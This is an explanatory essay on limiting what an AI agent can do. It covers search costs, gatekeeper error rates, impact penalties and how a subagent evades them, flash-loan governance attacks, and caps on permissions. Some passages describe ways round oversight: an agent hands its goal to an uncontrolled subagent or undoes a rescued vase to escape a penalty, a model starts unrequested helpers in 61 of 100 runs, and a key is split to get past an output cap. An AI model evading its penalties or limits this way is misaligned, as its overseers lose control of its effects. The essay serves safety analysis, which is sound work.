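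average effect ≤ G(w, k) × R

G is about 2 × 10⁻³² dollars per bit for an agent that knows nothing about the key, and $7.8 million per bit for one that knows it. The vault is the same in both cases, so a bound on expected gain depends on the agent as well as the environment, and it can fail as soon as the agent learns something. The bound also limits only the average, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000.

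On an ideal universal machine, which has unlimited time and supply, even the average effect of random inputs has no computable limit. An agent that picks a program of up to R bits at random has at least a 1 in 2^(R+1) chance of picking the halting program with the largest effect, A(R). For any computable function f, 2^(R+1) × f(R) is also computable, so A(R) eventually exceeds it. The agent's average effect then exceeds f(R). On real machines, the supply limits the effect, so an input with a large effect can be too rare to raise the average much.

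### How much of the key an agent needs

Between knowing nothing and knowing the whole key, knowledge can replace work. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines *work-bounded complexity* as the length of the shortest input that lets a system succeed within a given amount of work. One example is a hidden string of n bits. The system receives the first few bits and tests every way of completing them. If it can afford w tests, the number of bits it needs is

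K(w) = n − ⌊log₂ w⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each extra bit halves the search. For the vault's 128-bit key, the formula gives:

| Tests the agent can afford | Bits of the key it must already know |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 119 |
| 1 trillion | 89 |
| 10²⁶ | 42 |

The last row is roughly the number of tests all the world's computers could do in a day if each test took one operation. Even with that many tests, an agent would already need to know almost a third of the key.

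Sunehag warns that these figures apply to one fixed procedure, and that another method may be faster. If the vault's software had generated the key from the time in seconds at some moment in the past year, there would be only about 32 million possibilities. An agent that knew this could try them all, however long the key was, because the protection comes from the key's randomness.

The essay *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* points out that a short key has large effects only where someone has already set up something, such as a vault, to respond to it. The agent must also know the rules, such as where to send the key and what the vault does. In the essay's simple model, a full list of the relevant rules takes more bits than the agent controls. But regular rules have short descriptions, much as a loop can replace a long list of instructions, so an agent can often learn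 them from little information.

### What random programs do

Pérez-Acle's simulation also shows how well blind search works on a machine that can run any program. The 2.2 million random programs consisted of 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. They could use three registers and the constants 0 to 7, and one of the available instructions opened the safe.

About one program in 60 opened it, so an agent sending random programs to such a machine with no gatekeeper would need only about 60 tries on average. Guessing fails against the vault because its designer made the right input rare, but most software has no such protection.

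The simulation mainly measured how often a gatekeeper would wrongly approve an unsafe program after running it for a fixed number of steps. When the gatekeeper ran each program for eight steps, it approved none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24, the longest. For the longest programs, running 16 steps reduced the share to 2.9%, and 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. With 64 steps, the gatekeeper approved only two unsafe programs in the whole sample.

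Pérez-Acle concludes that the hard cases are adversarial, not typical. Longer programs can follow the rule for more steps before breaking it, so no fixed test length is enough for all programs. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks whether each square number is below one million and opens the safe at step 1,001, when it finds one that isn't.

The simulation sampled instructions uniformly at random, and a different distribution would give different error rates, so Pérez-Acle doesn't treat these rates as estimates for deployed agents.

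### Inputs that anyone can look up

A capable agent can look up some inputs with large effects instead of guessing them, so its search budget hardly matters for those inputs. A cloud provider's manual gives the exact request that starts a virtual machine, and a request for 1,000 machines can be only three characters longer than a request for one. Brokers, banks and online shops publish similar instructions for sending orders.

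The manual doesn't include the customer's access key, which may be as hard to guess as the key to the vault. But an owner who wants an agent to rent machines has to give the agent that key, or access to a service that uses the key. The agent's expected gain is then close to the worst case, up to any spending limit the provider enforces.

Tools for AI agents often have labels that describe their effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). These labels are advisory, and although they help a careful agent avoid damage, a malicious agent could use them to find destructive tools.

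Documentation also helps the owner, who can look up which requests are powerful and block them. Undocumented inputs that take skill to find, such as the 376 bytes of the Slammer worm, are harder to plan for. An agent's chance of finding one can change with training. In an example from Sunehag, a system that succeeds in 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts to reach a 90% chance of success, while one that succeeds in 40% needs five. An expected gain measured for one model may therefore be far too low for its successor.

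### The subagent that escapes a penalty

The agent might get something else to act for it, and then a limit on the agent alone may miss most of the effect. Researchers have studied this problem in detail for *impact penalties*, which lower an AI's score when it changes its environment too much.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed penalising an AI for changes in what it is able to do. The designer picks a set of other goals. When the agent takes action a in situation s, it pays

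penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for that turn. Seizing a power station would make the agent much better at many other goals, so the penalty would be large. The penalty could instead compare the current situation with one in which the agent had never acted. But an agent penalized this way might rescue a vase, collect its reward, and then get rid of the vase to restore the outcome that would have occurred without it.

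Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* tests such penalties on a grid. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which stands for some kind of power. The robot starts eight squares from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, while a long corridor avoids it. If the penalty is heavy, the robot takes the long corridor.

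The robot can also build a second robot, a *subagent*, from nearby parts. Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one turn. The robot programs the subagent to wait two turns and then pursue the first robot's goal. Building the subagent doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which has zero penalty by definition, while the subagent pursues the goal without restraint.

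If the penalty instead compares the situation with one in which the robot never acted, it partly restrains the subagent. The subagent can take the short corridor, because the first robot is still eight squares from the red button. But it can't use up the red button's reward, since that would change what the first robot could achieve. The penalty, which was meant to keep the pair from gaining power, only stops them from using it in certain ways.

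This works only if the subagent ignores the first robot's orders. If the robot could shout "go south" and be obeyed, it could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would count that ability. The robot therefore escapes the penalty by giving up control of the subagent. Armstrong adds that the subagent needn't be intelligent. A boulder rolling past the red button would also work, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose to turn south.

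Penalties for losing power work better. If the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button itself, so it is penalized unless the subagent will obey it. This agrees with *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which predicts that penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility will favour subagents it can easily stop or redirect.

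### Replies to the subagent argument

One proposal is to measure changes in the world rather than the agent's abilities. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that such a measure does not depend on who caused a change. The effect used to calculate gain is a measure of this kind. If releasing a subagent leads to a million messages, they all count as an effect of the release. A gain bound would therefore cover subagents, while a cap on what the first agent owns does not.

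Comparing the world with and without an agent can still miss its impact when there are two agents. Arbital's *Low impact*, which credits the point to Armstrong, describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Removing either one changes almost nothing, so each appears to have almost no impact, even if their combined impact is large. To measure the combined impact, the comparison has to remove both AIs.

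A commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with inaction and penalising high ability directly. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the chosen goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents.

Another approach is to restrict the subagent directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent with five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. Any subagent it starts inherits the same objectives. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that the system breaks its safety rules over a fixed number of rounds. The bound depends on how accurately the system has learned its objectives.

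If someone tampers with a subagent, inheritance no longer guarantees anything, and Nayebi shows that the halting problem rules out a general check of modified agents. Inheritance also covers only what the designer recognises as a subagent. It would cover the helpers that current agents start without being asked, but not a boulder, a hired contractor or a bank. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 started such helpers in 61 of 100 runs.

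### Flash loans

People and companies regularly control resources they don't own. Flash loans are an extreme case. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how they work on the Ethereum blockchain. A borrower takes a loan, uses the money and repays it, all within one transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network undoes the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral and anyone can borrow everything in the lending pool. The largest pool held more than $1 billion in September 2020.

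In July 2020, a trader borrowed about $2 million in digital dollars, made two exchanges at slightly different prices, repaid the loan and kept about $16,000. In February 2020, another borrower had used a loan of 10,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, to distort a market price. The loan was worth about $2.6 million, some 20,000 times the transaction fees of roughly $132. Some lenders also charge interest. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) gives a fee of 0.05% at one large lender, Aave, which comes to $500,000 on a $1 billion loan and can be paid out of the proceeds.

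A cap on the borrower's account balance would miss such a loan if the balance were checked only between transactions. Capping the borrower's losses would not help either, because an unsuccessful transaction costs little more than the fee. The lending pool does limit the size of the loan, and the borrower can use the money only in ways that allow repayment moments later.

Voting is one such use, because it doesn't spend the money. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in April 2022 on Beanstalk, an online financial project whose members voted in proportion to their holdings. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion and held about 80% of the votes for a single transaction, which was long enough to approve a transfer of $182 million to themselves. Beanstalk required a day's wait before this kind of emergency vote, but members could vote with new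 holdings immediately.

Wango and colleagues discuss defences that limit what borrowed assets can do, not how much anyone can borrow. When counting votes, a project can include only the holdings that members had at an earlier date. It can also multiply each holding by the time its owner has kept it, or has agreed to lock it up. A flash loan lasts for no time, so even a billion borrowed dollars would carry no votes. These defences also give honest newcomers little or no say at first.

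Such rules have to cover every route. UPCX, another blockchain project, delayed withdrawals by ordinary users but not actions by administrators. In April 2025, an attacker who had taken over an administrator's account removed the delay, and the project lost $70 million.

### Caps on ownership, output and permissions

| Cap on | What it limits | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | What the agent can spend or use up itself | Loans, rented machines, independent subagents |
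| Output bits | How many different messages the agent can choose between | A short key or a powerful order |
| Permissions | Which actions the agent may take, and how often | A permitted service with no gain bound |

A cap on what an agent owns works best when producing effects uses up its own resources and nobody will lend it more, as with the 500 sheets in the printer's tray.

A cap on output works best when it is very small. An agent that may send only one bit can choose only between two outcomes. A comment on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* gives the example of a button that opens or closes many doors at once. If the owner can accept both outcomes, it is safe to let the agent control the button. With 128 bits, there are too many possible messages for the owner to check.

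Setting the output cap below the length of a key may not protect the vault either. Suppose an agent knows the 128-bit key but may send only 100 bits to an accomplice. The accomplice then has to try about 268 million combinations for the remaining 28 bits, which is easy for a computer unless the vault limits the number of attempts.

Permissions can cover borrowed resources as well as owned ones, because they apply to the action itself. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions two systems that enforce them from outside the model. Progent gives each tool call the least privilege it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. If the agent may use tool i at most nᵢ times, and each use has an effect of at most gᵢ, then

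effects ≤ n₁ × g₁ + n₂ × g₂ + …

An agent that may make 20 payments of up to $100 and rent three machines at up to $50 each can spend at most $2,150 if it can't gain further rights. The rent doesn't limit what the machines do, so the owner has to limit that separately, for example by keeping them off the internet. If the agent may also email strangers, the formula gives no limit, because an email has no known maximum cost.
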